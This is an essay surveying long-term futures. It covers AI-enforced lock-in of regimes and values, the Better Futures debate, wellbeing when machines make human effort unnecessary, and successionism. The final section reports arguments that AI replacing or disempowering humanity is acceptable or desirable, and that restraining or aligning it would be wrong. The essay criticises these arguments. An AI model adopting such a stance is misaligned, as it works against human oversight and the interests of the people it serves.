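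People call the result stable totalitarianism, meaning total control by a regime that has removed the usual causes of its own downfall. It might not feel oppressive to those who live under it. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems, and the makers of an AI system can choose its goals. A dictator could fill the world with minds that sincerely admired him, so he would not need to spy on them.

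### How low the risk of collapse must be

If a regime has the same chance p of ending each year, its chance of lasting n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ

and this shrinks quickly.

| Yearly chance of ending | Lasts a century | Lasts a millennium | Lasts a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 1 million | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 37% |
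| 1 in 10 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 90% |

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.7 in a million. But the risk doesn't have to start that low. If it is 1% a year for the first century and then falls tenfold every century as the regime improves its defences, it has a 37% chance of lasting the first century and about a 33% chance of lasting forever. Rulers who are secure for a short time can use that time to make themselves secure for longer, which MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, calls "lock-in escape velocity".

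### How AI could keep an institution the same

An institution that wanted to last would first need an exact record of its values. Written records are poorly suited to this, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they think of embryo research. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a mind instead. An AI system could spend years discussing the founders' wishes with them, including how to handle thousands of unusual cases, and later generations could consult it. If mind uploading becomes possible, the founders could store their own minds.

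Digital copies also resist decay. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of being wrong at a given point in the record, and the errors are independent, the majority will be wrong there only 0.03% of the time. With nine copies, the chance is about one in 80 million. Keeping the copies on different continents protects the record from fires and earthquakes.

The institution would then need AI systems to carry out the recorded values. Researchers don't yet know how to align advanced AI reliably, but Finnveden and colleagues think aligning these systems would be easier. They would need to be only about as capable as people. They could be slow and expensive, because an institution that had already beaten its rivals could ban faster systems. Small errors in their values might not matter. A system meant to prevent the use of terrible weapons could misjudge a few borderline cases and still stop the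 clear ones.

Loyal systems could still change as they learned. For example, a constitution written before anyone could copy a human mind might protect "citizens". After centuries of enforcing it, an AI system might rule that copies aren't citizens. To check the ruling, the institution could start up several fresh versions of the original system, explain the case to each in a different way and compare their answers. MacAskill likens this to letting the US Supreme Court consult the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton. If the fresh versions disagreed, an institution more concerned with preventing change than avoiding error could forbid anyone to discuss the question. In the extreme, it could halt all progress in philosophy and technology.

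Finally, the institution would have to survive disasters and enemies. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural existential risk is about one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. At that rate, the institution would have less than an even chance of lasting a million years. But the estimate is for people, who would starve if an asteroid or volcano filled the sky with dust. AI systems could run on nuclear power until it cleared. To guard against enemies, an institution with overwhelming military and economic power could afford to have AI watch every person. Much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

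Finnveden and colleagues conclude that it is more likely than not that a society could be made to last a trillion years, unless it met aliens. They are especially confident that one could be made to last millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve that by letting everything stagnate. They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less certain of those about alignment and drift.

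It is unclear whether people would choose to make an institution permanent. Perhaps almost nobody would build one that they couldn't change later, but leaders might take the first steps for ordinary reasons. If AI made wars and revolutions happen at machine speed, leaders might need extraordinarily stable institutions just to live out their natural lives in safety. Making those institutions last even longer might then take little extra effort.

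### Reasons to doubt that anything lasts that long

Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century could be the most important in history, and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". A common objection is that history has always been changing, so the effects of anything people do now will eventually fade. MacAskill replies that this change could still end, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest.

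The reply shows that flux can end, but not that it will end soon. Majority voting, for example, corrects only independent errors, so if all nine copies of a system share a flaw from their original training, they will all give the same wrong answer. Finnveden and colleagues accept that they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

A regime would also struggle to know how stable it was. After a century without a failure, it could be 95% confident only that its yearly risk of failure was below about 3%. Showing in the same way that the yearly risk was below one in a million would take three million years. Simulations would be faster, but they would test only for dangers that somebody had thought to include. A regime could be stable without knowing it, but this uncertainty is a reason to distrust anyone who is sure that a given design would last.

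The case that bad conditions could last indefinitely is stronger than the case that any particular regime could. If each regime lasts 1,000 years and has a 90% chance of being followed by another just as bad, bad rule lasts 10,000 years on average. A short-lived government could also make a lasting decision. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* points out that if defenders of a star system can always beat attackers, the first division of the stars could shape who owns them indefinitely.

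AI could plausibly make regimes last far longer than any in history. The arguments that they could last thousands of years are much more convincing than the arguments for a trillion, but even thousands of years is long enough for early mistakes to do great harm.

### How people in charge could still waste the future

Lock-in could happen without a tyrant. A believer might one day edit her own mind so that no evidence could shake her faith, and parents might choose their children's convictions. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and new ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, people who lived forever or designed their successors to agree with them could end it while trying to do good.

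In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) argues that people could keep control, avoid every obvious disaster and still lose most of what the future could have been worth. To illustrate, he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction and permanent disempowerment this century, and that the future would then be 10% as good as it could be. Removing all the risk would raise the expected value of the future from 8% of the maximum to 10%. Leaving the risk unchanged but making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. MacAskill concedes that the second might be much harder to do.

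The 10% figure needs a defence, since many people would expect a rich and free society to do far better. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people, on Earth or beyond it, are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and there is very little suffering, even among animals.

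They then list ways such a world could still go badly wrong without its inhabitants noticing. It might fill one solar system when it could have filled billions of galaxies. Its laws might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs. It might mistreat digital minds. People might live in permanent bliss without knowledge or friendship, which would be a disaster if those things matter in themselves. But if only conscious experience matters, giving up some of that bliss for knowledge and friendship could be a waste.

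Past societies made moral errors of this size, such as slavery, and often neither the perpetrators nor the victims recognised them. Many moral views also condemn the present, but for different reasons. Opponents of abortion see more than 70 million wrongful deaths a year, while environmentalists object to the destruction of species.

### Whether small mistakes multiply

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that these matters might combine by multiplication. A society that scores 80% on each of ten matters would then score only 11% overall, and one that scores 95% on each would score 60%. In their own simple model, each factor takes a random value between zero and one. With five factors, the average future scores 3%, and only one in a thousand reaches about 48%. They compare this to someone whose life goes well in every respect except for chronic pain, which can reduce her well-being to roughly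 that of an average person.

The result depends heavily on the assumption. Here is the same society, with 80% on each of ten matters, under three different rules.

| How the ten matters combine | Value of the future |
|---|---|
| Take the average | 80% |
| Multiply them all | 11% |
| Comfort and freedom guarantee 70%, and the ten matters multiply to decide the rest | 73% |

The third rule represents the view that a comfortable, free world already has most of what matters. Someone with this view can accept that the society made ten mistakes and still think the future went well.

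The number of factors is also somewhat arbitrary. If "health" scores 80%, splitting it into physical and mental health at 80% each cuts the total by a fifth, though nothing in the world has changed. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply to the series, observes that with hundreds of factors the average future could have something like 10⁻²⁰ of the best possible value. About 200 factors at 80% each would be enough. The reply takes this as a sign that MacAskill understates how much his argument implies, but it could equally be a reason to distrust the model.

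Another objection in the same reply is that the factors never fall below zero, although people could easily produce a future worse than nothing, such as one full of suffering. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix this, because multiplying two of them gives a positive number. A better model would have to subtract the bad from the good.

The chance of success also depends on whether the outcomes are independent. If each of the ten matters has an 80% chance of going right and a single error ruins everything, the chance of success is 11% when the outcomes are independent. It rises to 80% if one institution decides all ten and gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. Good ways of making decisions could therefore be worth far more than getting any one question right.

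### Whether a good world is good enough

In addition to their argument from multiplication, Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish between two kinds of moral view. They call a view "fussy" if very few likely futures achieve at least half the value of the best feasible one, and "easygoing" if many do. They measure the value of futures by comparing gambles. On a fussy view, a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than the certainty of any one of many futures that seem wonderful.

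Most people would probably refuse that gamble if the sure thing were the common-sense utopia. This is some evidence for an easygoing view, but it is not decisive, since they might refuse only because they think nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that the fussy conclusion is not intuitively obvious, but reply that people who get what they want soon find new things to want, so a future that looks nearly perfect to us now might look mediocre to those living in it.

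They also argue that easygoing views are hard to state without odd implications. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, an ideal society that fills only the Milky Way achieves about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. An easygoing view must therefore hold that value has an upper limit, and that one good solar system reaches at least half of that limit.

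Such a view must also account for suffering. One option is to cap the total value of good things, put a similar cap on the total badness of bad things, and subtract the second total from the first. But then a single terrible solar system among billions of good galaxies would cancel at least half of the good, so a good future would have to contain almost no suffering. The other option is to subtract first and cap the result. On that view, a million galaxies of misery and a million of happiness cancel out, yet adding one happy solar system makes the whole future mostly great.

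These are real difficulties, but they arise because the argument depends on rating every possible future with one number. Someone who thinks it good for people to live freely and well, and has no opinion about the galaxies, may not hold a view that gives such ratings. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that some reasonable views don't allow futures to be compared this way.

In April 2026, Moorhouse took questions about the series in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said that what he called "humanity forever" views, which are less open to changes in values, were "not totally doomed". He also warned that describing futures as fractions of the best possible value could mislead. A future with a hundred-thousandth of that value sounds barren, but it could be far better than the present world with all its suffering removed.

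### Whether people would come to agree

People can reach even a rare outcome if they aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but engineers found some that do. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people with enough time and good AI advisers would converge on the right values and act on them.

People's agreement today about what is good offers only limited reassurance that they will agree in the future. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but partly because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has them, people will have to choose between those goals. Their views may then diverge, just as two people who walk in different directions from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

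Past moral progress is hard to extrapolate. Women, workers and enslaved people helped win their rights by protesting and organising. Animals and people who don't yet exist can't do this, and companies could design digital minds that never complained. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, in which case they might not suit an economy that no longer needs human labour.

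AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad logic, which would settle some moral disputes. But people might choose advisers that share their assumptions, as politicians do now, or ignore advice they dislike. For example, a man might suspect that after a thousand years of reflection he would give the money for his wife's birthday present to strangers, but he would probably still buy the present.

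There is only weak evidence so far that great wealth makes people more generous, though it might, because a tenth house adds less to life than a first. Moorhouse and MacAskill put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion. A 5% return on that would be $800 billion a year, and billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some selfish wishes also have no natural limit, such as wanting more galaxies than a rival.

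Their main argument is a dilemma. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, they may be so strange that people wouldn't want to follow them. If there are none, there is little reason to expect people who reflect in different ways to agree. Two people might both decide that only happiness matters and still disagree about which of countless possible experiences is the happiest.

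The second half of the dilemma is persuasive only if agreement has to be that exact. On an easygoing view, it would be enough for people to agree to end poverty, cruelty and oppression, which looks much more likely.

### Whether trade could make up for disagreement

People who disagree can still bargain. Suppose two groups each control 500 galaxies. The first wants a good life in the Milky Way and barely cares about anything beyond it, while the second values every galaxy equally. The first could give the second its other 499 galaxies in return for a guarantee of its safety. It would lose almost nothing it cares about, and the second group would nearly double what it has.

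Trade achieves less when both groups want as much as possible of the same thing. Two sects that worship different gods may have more in common with each other than with an environmentalist, but each could strike a better deal with the environmentalist. Groups that want the same resources gain from trade only if they can find a use for them that pleases both. For example, two groups might have 1,000 galaxies between them, with one group valuing bliss and the other wisdom. Dividing the galaxies equally would give each group 50% of what it wants. If beings with both qualities are 80% as good to each group as its ideal, filling all the galaxies with them would give each group 80%.

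Threats could destroy these gains. A group that cares nothing about animals could threaten to torture them unless a group that does care gives in to its demands. Threats that people carry out are especially harmful if suffering counts for more than happiness, and MacAskill tentatively estimates that it counts four to ten times as much. By that estimate, if people spent a tenth of all resources on carrying out such threats and used the rest perfectly, the future would score between 50% and slightly below zero.

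Trade also requires that people with good values have something to trade. If a small group has seized power, those values may not be represented at all. A majority could also outlaw what a minority most wants to buy. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at under 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% after considering the case for trade and convergence, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. These numbers are judgements that depend on a fussy view of value, and would be much higher on an easygoing view.

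### Keeping options open

If nobody knows which future is best, people could put off the choices they can't reverse. MacAskill calls a society well placed to do this a "viatopia". It has a very low risk of catastrophe, lets many moral views flourish, and makes major decisions thoughtfully. One version is the long reflection, which Ord discusses in *The precipice*. Humanity would first make itself safe and then take as long as it needed to decide what to do with the universe.

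At the rate given earlier, waiting 10,000 years would put only about one part in 550,000 of the reachable universe out of range. The delay could do much more harm to people alive today if it also held back medicines or other technologies that would help them. A society could reduce this harm by postponing only decisions that are hard to undo, such as dividing up the stars or fixing the values of new minds.

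No one would have to agree on a long delay at the start. *Why Viatopia is Important* describes a global constitutional convention whose delegates keep extending it as they discover more questions to consider. The delegates might plan to meet for two years, learn enough to see that they need 20, and then learn that they need 200.

But this is also a case of lock-in escape velocity, though with better intentions. Rulers who wanted to keep power could also announce that the world wasn't ready to decide. Somebody would also have to stop impatient groups from launching probes or building forbidden AI in the meantime, which would take much the same surveillance and force as a permanent regime. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to make an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. They accept that building one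 might require some of the same methods as locking in particular values.

Like the AI system that drew up the council's shortlist, whoever set the convention's agenda could decide its result. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a society too anxious about moral error could become so meddling and paranoid that it stifles the freedom it needs to learn.

It would help if the convention's powers expired after ten years unless a broad majority renewed them, and if its AI enforcers stopped obeying on that date. Delegates who wanted to stay would then have to persuade people. But expiry could also end the convention's protection just when an impatient group was ready to act.

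A long reflection, like a dictatorship, is less likely to survive the longer it has to last. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody captures the process, a 50-year debate has about a 60% chance of staying free to the end, and a 1,000-year debate has almost none. A society that couldn't get the risk much lower would do better to keep the debate short and first settle the questions that somebody might otherwise settle by force.

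## Whether people can live well when their efforts are not needed

Even a society that settled those questions well might leave its members with nothing useful to do. Everyone could have a generous income, live in safety and vote in elections that matter, while machines do every useful task better than people can. Ezra Klein presents a similar future as a bargain in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, the Bulgarian version of a New York Times essay. Americans press a red button, and China, which stands for AI, pulls so far ahead that they can barely follow its science or industry. In return they get new medicines, cheap energy and perhaps no need to work. In Klein's bargain people also lose control over events, but some would hesitate to press the button even if they kept their political rights, because little they did afterwards would make any difference.

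### How much there would be left to do

A bus driver who loses her job to software is unemployed, but she can still coach a children's football team that would otherwise have no coach. If a machine coaches better and costs nothing, the team doesn't need her either, and she can do nothing for other people that a machine couldn't do better. She can still go running to stay healthy. If a pill keeps her just as fit, effort no longer improves even her own life.

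In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom describes two stages in which human effort stops being needed. He calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy", because people could still build a culture around hobbies, study and family. In "deep redundancy", machines also remove the practical reason for many of those activities. People now have to study Italian to learn it, but a future device might put the language straight into their brains. Technology might also let them adjust their moods, so that they felt bored only if they wanted to.

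Even then, some efforts would have to come from a particular person. If a widow promised her husband that she would tend his grave, having a robot tend it would not keep her promise. Bostrom thinks traditions, friendships and other people's wishes could supply many purposes of this kind. He also warns against dismissing pleasure, and thinks people could enjoy beauty, do activities for their own sake, and set themselves goals in order to have something to strive for. He accepts that some kinds of purpose would disappear, such as rescuing a family from hunger. But he points out that a future can be very good to live in even if it is dull to read about. Wars make better stories than peace does, but most people would still rather live in peace.

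Goals that people set themselves are the weakest part of this defence, because people have to keep turning down easier ways to reach them. A climber who walks up a mountain beside a cable car has to refuse it at every station. Refusing is easier if she belongs to a club that forbids riding it, and then she is playing something like a game.

### Whether games are enough

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but agrees not to carry it there, because the rule makes the activity possible. Suits argued that in a utopia where people could instantly have anything they wanted, playing games would be the only thing left to do, and therefore the ideal of existence. One of his characters, William Seeker, wants to do science in a world where computers already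 store all the answers. He can if he doesn't look them up, as someone can enjoy a crossword without turning to the solution.

Suits ended the book with the worry that people like Seeker might decide their lives weren't worth living if they realised they were only playing games.

John Danaher, a philosopher, is more confident in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks most work is bad for people and would be glad to see it go. He worries about automation in the rest of life, because it can break the link between what people do and what happens. He considers whether people should merge with machines to stay useful, but prefers a "virtual utopia" in which they stop competing with machines and pursue games and other projects whose results have no great practical importance. A chess club is virtual in his sense, even though it needs no headset and its members gain real skill and make real friends.

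Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether people would plug into a machine that gave them any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. He expected most to refuse, because they want to do things and not merely feel as if they had. Games answer part of this objection to a life in which effort is not needed, because a chess player really does win her games.

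People may also refuse partly because they prefer whatever life they already have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave for their real life. When he told them nothing about that life, only about half chose to leave. Nearly all should have chosen to leave if reality were all that mattered to them.

A harder objection is that achievement requires someone to need the result. Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog, in *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), list four things people get from work besides pay: excellence, community, recognition and the chance to contribute to society. A chess club can provide the first three, but society does not depend on it. Thomas Hurka (2006) argued that games are valuable because they are difficult, but he thought an equally difficult activity was worth more if it also achieved something good.

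If this objection requires each person to be irreplaceable, it also implies that much of the work people do now is pointless. Another qualified driver could take over a bus driver's route tomorrow, and a scientist's rival might have made the same discovery six months later, but few people think this makes their work pointless. The driver may care that somebody has to drive the bus and that today they are the one doing it. Advanced AI would remove even this weaker condition, because the bus would run without any human driver.

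### What happens when people stop working

The classic study of life without work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team that collected diaries, school essays and meal records, and timed people as they walked down the main street. About three-quarters of the 478 families lived on unemployment relief. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though villagers had more free time than before and the library had stopped charging. Men could hardly say what they had done all day, while women, who still had homes to run, kept more structure in their days.

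The team also sorted 100 families by how well they were coping and compared their monthly incomes.

| Attitude | Families | Income per adult, in schillings |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 16 | 34 |
| Resigned | 48 | 30 |
| In despair | 11 | 25 |
| Apathetic | 25 | 19 |

The poorest families in Marienthal coped worst, so the study can't separate the effects of losing work from those of losing money. Later research confirms that unemployed people suffer but doesn't fully explain why. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser (2009) combined hundreds of studies and found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people and 16% of those with jobs.

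An experiment in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh came closer to separating the effects of work and income. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 refugees to a simple paid job, about the same money without work, or a comparison group. Work improved people's mental well-being considerably more than money alone did, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay. This is the best evidence that income isn't enough, but the participants had very little else to do and couldn't freely leave the camp.

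Being out of work also carries a stigma. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) followed Germans who went from long-term unemployment into retirement. Their daily routines hardly changed, but they became more satisfied with their lives. People who retired from a job did not become more satisfied. The most likely explanation is that people don't expect pensioners to have a job.

Illness often causes people to retire, so it is hard to tell whether retirement itself does harm. Economists therefore compare people whom pension rules encouraged to retire at different ages.

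- Norma Coe and Gema Zamarro (2011) used the official retirement ages of European countries, and found that retirement made people 35% less likely to report fair or poor health.
- Hans Bloemen and colleagues (2017) studied Dutch civil servants who received a temporary offer of early retirement. Among men, retiring early cut the chance of dying within five years by 2.6 percentage points.
- Andreas Kuhn and colleagues (2010) found the opposite in Austria, where each extra year of early retirement raised male manual workers' risk of dying before 67 by 2.4 percentage points.
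- Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis (2010) compared the United States with European countries and concluded that early retirement weakens people's memory.

The findings may conflict because the Dutch officials accepted an attractive offer, while many of the Austrians were leaving declining industries. Choice and circumstances seem to matter at least as much as whether anyone needs the work.

Trials of unconditional cash show what people do with money that doesn't depend on work. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month. They worked slightly more than a comparison group and rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, compared with the other group's 6.8, though fewer than a third answered the survey. In a larger American trial, Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others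 $50. The $1,000 group worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the $50 group and spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their stress fell in the first year, but the improvement then faded.

All these people lived in societies that depended on work, which biases the evidence in both directions. Unemployed people feel ashamed partly because their neighbours have jobs, so the studies may exaggerate how bad it would be if nobody had one. But pensioners enjoy respect for what they did before they retired, and often look after grandchildren whose parents are at work. People who receive temporary cash have good reason to keep their skills and contacts for when it stops. Such status and habits depend on other people working and might fade if nobody did, so the studies may also make life without work look easier than it would be.

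### What mathematicians lost in October 2026

Research mathematicians have recently faced a partial version of the problem of living well when their efforts are not needed. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company gave its agents 4,000 problems and claimed to have solved at least 372. The average solution took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. Only 127 solutions came with code that lets a computer check the logic. By the time Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), three manuscripts were gone. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified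 until others can reproduce the results.

Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) draws on more than a hundred testimonies posted on the blog Proofs and Prompts. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, cried so hard that he woke his daughter. Every major open problem he had mentioned in public had been solved. Some of the distress was about careers. Tristan Humbert, who was applying for research posts, spent the morning rewriting a plan that had just become obsolete. A guaranteed income would have eased some of his fear.

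It would have done less for Tasmin Chu, a young mathematician who grieved for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on her problem. Like Suits's Seeker, she could still try to work it out without reading the answer. But Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, remarked that nobody can unhear a spoiler, and researchers, unlike crossword solvers, also hope to be the first to know the answer.

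Many mathematicians reply that the main point of their work is understanding, not answers. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes an open letter in which leading mathematicians call solving problems only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. Peter Scholze, quoted by the University of Edinburgh, also says that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. On this view, much work remains, because a machine can prove a theorem for a mathematician but can't understand it for her. This is a good reason for mathematicians to keep doing mathematics, but a weaker reason to think that others will still need them, since an AI system might also explain the theorem to students better than they could.

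Others want to keep machines out of mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics wrote that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", in a statement reported in The Indian Express' *Mathematicians did not ask for this*. *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* (2026) puts its membership at over 1,000. Its "vegetarian" members refuse to work with AI companies or to write papers with chatbots, and its "vegans" use no AI in their research. Their motives include protecting jobs, protecting the environment and keeping mathematics rewarding. For the last of these, the pledge works like Suits's rules, which forbid the efficient method so that the activity remains possible. The members would probably dislike the comparison, because they regard mathematics as a science and not a game.

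The mood among mathematicians is mixed. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports interviews with more than 20 mathematicians in July, before the release, many of whom were optimistic about their own work in the near future. Abhishek Saha, a professor in London, had used AI to do weeks of routine work in a day and felt like a conductor who no longer had to be the whole orchestra, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). When leading mathematicians met at the Royal Society at the end of October, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) found plenty of excitement, along with nostalgia for "early 2026". Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, described a kind of grief but was cautiously cheerful overall, according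 to Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026). He has moved to OpenAI to work on AI safety, where he thinks people urgently need help, but he could not make a move like that if AI could do everything.

This is weak evidence about how people would live in the long run. People who felt devastated had more reason to post a testimony, and most wrote within days. Mathematicians are also unusual. Crooked Timber's *On the demise of Contemporary Professional Mathematics* (2026), by a philosopher, observes that they resemble a closed guild, whereas philosophers have no agreed list of important open questions. A profession that awards honour for solving listed problems is especially exposed to a machine that solves them. Klein's father is a mathematician too, but like the German pensioners, he no longer had to prove himself. After OpenAI's systems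 settled two central problems of his field in an afternoon, he told his son that for the first time he was glad to be retired.

### Whether people would adapt

A computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, yet far more people play chess now than did then, and the top players still earn a living. Go has survived too, but that did not console the champion Lee Sedol, who had built his life on being the best. He retired in 2019, three years after losing to an AI system, and said that even the best human could not defeat it.

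Alberto, in *Audience at a Magic Show*, doubts that mathematics will go the same way as chess, because people enjoy watching other people play chess but want only results from mathematics. He is probably right about spectators and research funders. He also admits that he has been "mere audience" all his life, since he couldn't follow the human proofs either. Klein says the same of his father's work. Most people have never contributed to the frontier of knowledge and find purpose instead as parents, friends and neighbours. Their lives would change most if machines replaced them in those roles too, and AI companions might compete with them for some of them.

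In 1930, John Maynard Keynes predicted that his grandchildren's generation might need to work only 15 hours a week. He looked forward to this but dreaded the adjustment, because people would have only a few decades to drop the habits of countless generations. The evidence supports a hard transition, as he expected, more than it supports permanent misery. Much of the harm in the studies came from poverty, shame and having no choice, all of which a rich society could reduce. Children born into a society that didn't need their work would never learn to judge themselves by a job.

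A hard transition could still hurt most people alive. Suppose everyone over 25 suffers when machines take over human work, everyone younger adapts, and people live to 80. If the population is spread evenly across those ages, about 69% of people suffer, and the last of them dies 55 years later. If medicine greatly extended lives in that time, those who never adapted could suffer for far longer.

Adaptation would also not satisfy people who think contributing is good in itself. They would say that a person raised in Nozick's experience machine was missing something, even if she were perfectly content. If they are right, a world that needs nobody's efforts has permanently lost something of value, however happy people are. But to call that loss an existential catastrophe, they would have to believe that being needed makes up most of what is worthwhile in life. Few people believe this about a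 four-year-old, or about a retired parent who spends her days with friends and a garden.

It is less certain that people could live well under deep redundancy, because even the four-year-old is learning to do things for herself, and no society has ever made that unnecessary. For the nearer prospect of mass unemployment, the German study suggests a cheap precaution, which is for governments that pay people who can no longer find work to treat them as retired, rather than require them to keep applying for jobs that machines already do.

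## Whether the end of human control would be bad

Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity as the leading force in the world can be acceptable or good. Successionists often share the pessimists' forecasts but deny that the result would have to be bad. People who retire usually leave their work to younger people who will do it differently, and few of them consider that a catastrophe. Some people think humanity could leave the world to AI in the same spirit.

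Scott Alexander uses "successionism" more narrowly in *Against Against Handover*, for the view that AI should take over even if it kills people or tramples on their interests. He rejects that view and defends what he calls "handoverism", which puts human interests first but holds that aligned AI systems might serve them better than human rulers do. A handoverist would therefore count a future without people as a failure, though a successionist might accept it.

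### Losing control to descendants

Robin Hanson argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that people were always going to lose control to descendants with other values. He assumes that culture shapes people a great deal, that it has changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At 50 times today's pace, someone with 40 years left to live would see 2,000 years' worth of cultural change. Her grandchildren would be more powerful than she was and might want things she found appalling. Hanson asks why it should matter so much whether such successors are made of metal or flesh. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Quillette, 2023), he attributes the fear of AI partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a general fear of change.

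A pessimist could accept all this and conclude that rapid cultural change is dangerous too. Hanson replies that most people would have voted against most past changes had they foreseen them, and so would have lost the benefits. But the people who now call those changes progress grew up with the values the changes produced. Almost any successor would approve of the history that led to it, so its approval is weak evidence that the history was good.

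Grandchildren may also differ from us much less than AI systems could. Human children in every culture feel pain and grow attached to the people who raise them, while training could give an AI system almost any goal. Hanson says people who fear AI more than human descendants can't explain much about why. Shared biology is a reasonable explanation, though a weaker one if descendants redesigned their own brains. AI systems that learn from human writing may also pick up some human values. Hanson also concedes that older people might not get to retire peacefully on their investments if the world changed that fast.

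*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* uses the decline of the 18th-century aristocracy as a warning for humanity. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, replied in a comment that the aristocrats could have tried to stop the Industrial Revolution and keep their power for longer, but few people today wish they had. Barnett thinks peaceful human disempowerment looks similarly untroubling if AI agents deserve control of the future as much as human children do.

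The comparison works best for relative disempowerment. English aristocrats lost their share of power slowly, and their descendants still have votes, legal rights and often large houses. Russian aristocrats fared much worse after 1917, so a group that is losing power can't count on a gentle decline. The people who gained from the English aristocrats' loss undoubtedly had feelings and interests of their own, and Barnett's argument depends on the same being true of AI.

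### Succession as an aim

Other successionists would welcome the change. One is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on how machines learn from experience. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because no authority can make all of humanity act together, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will gain power over time. In a 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he said people should embrace the change with courage and pride.

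Even if all four steps are right, they only support a forecast that succession will happen, and Sutton's reasons for welcoming it are separate. Ageing is inevitable too, but people still treat its effects and try to delay them. Sutton told Jacobin that human understanding and consciousness could continue "without meat humans" (*Can Humanity Survive AI*, 2024). Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, replied that people with such views were playing dice with humanity's future.

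Sutton also compares AI systems to children. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. They wouldn't, but they spend about 18 years teaching the child before giving up control, and the police would stop a grown child who attacked them. The comparison is a good reason not to treat an AI system with feelings as a mere tool, but it does little to justify giving AI systems power before anyone knows how they will use it.

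Sigal Samuel, writing for Vox, defines successionists as people who think AI could become morally better than humans, and that it would then be wrong to hold it back or even to align it with human values. In September 2025, successionists met at the New York Academy of Sciences to discuss creating a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond people that they would want it to replace humanity. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them he wanted AI to remain a tool for people. Dan Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the event, replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

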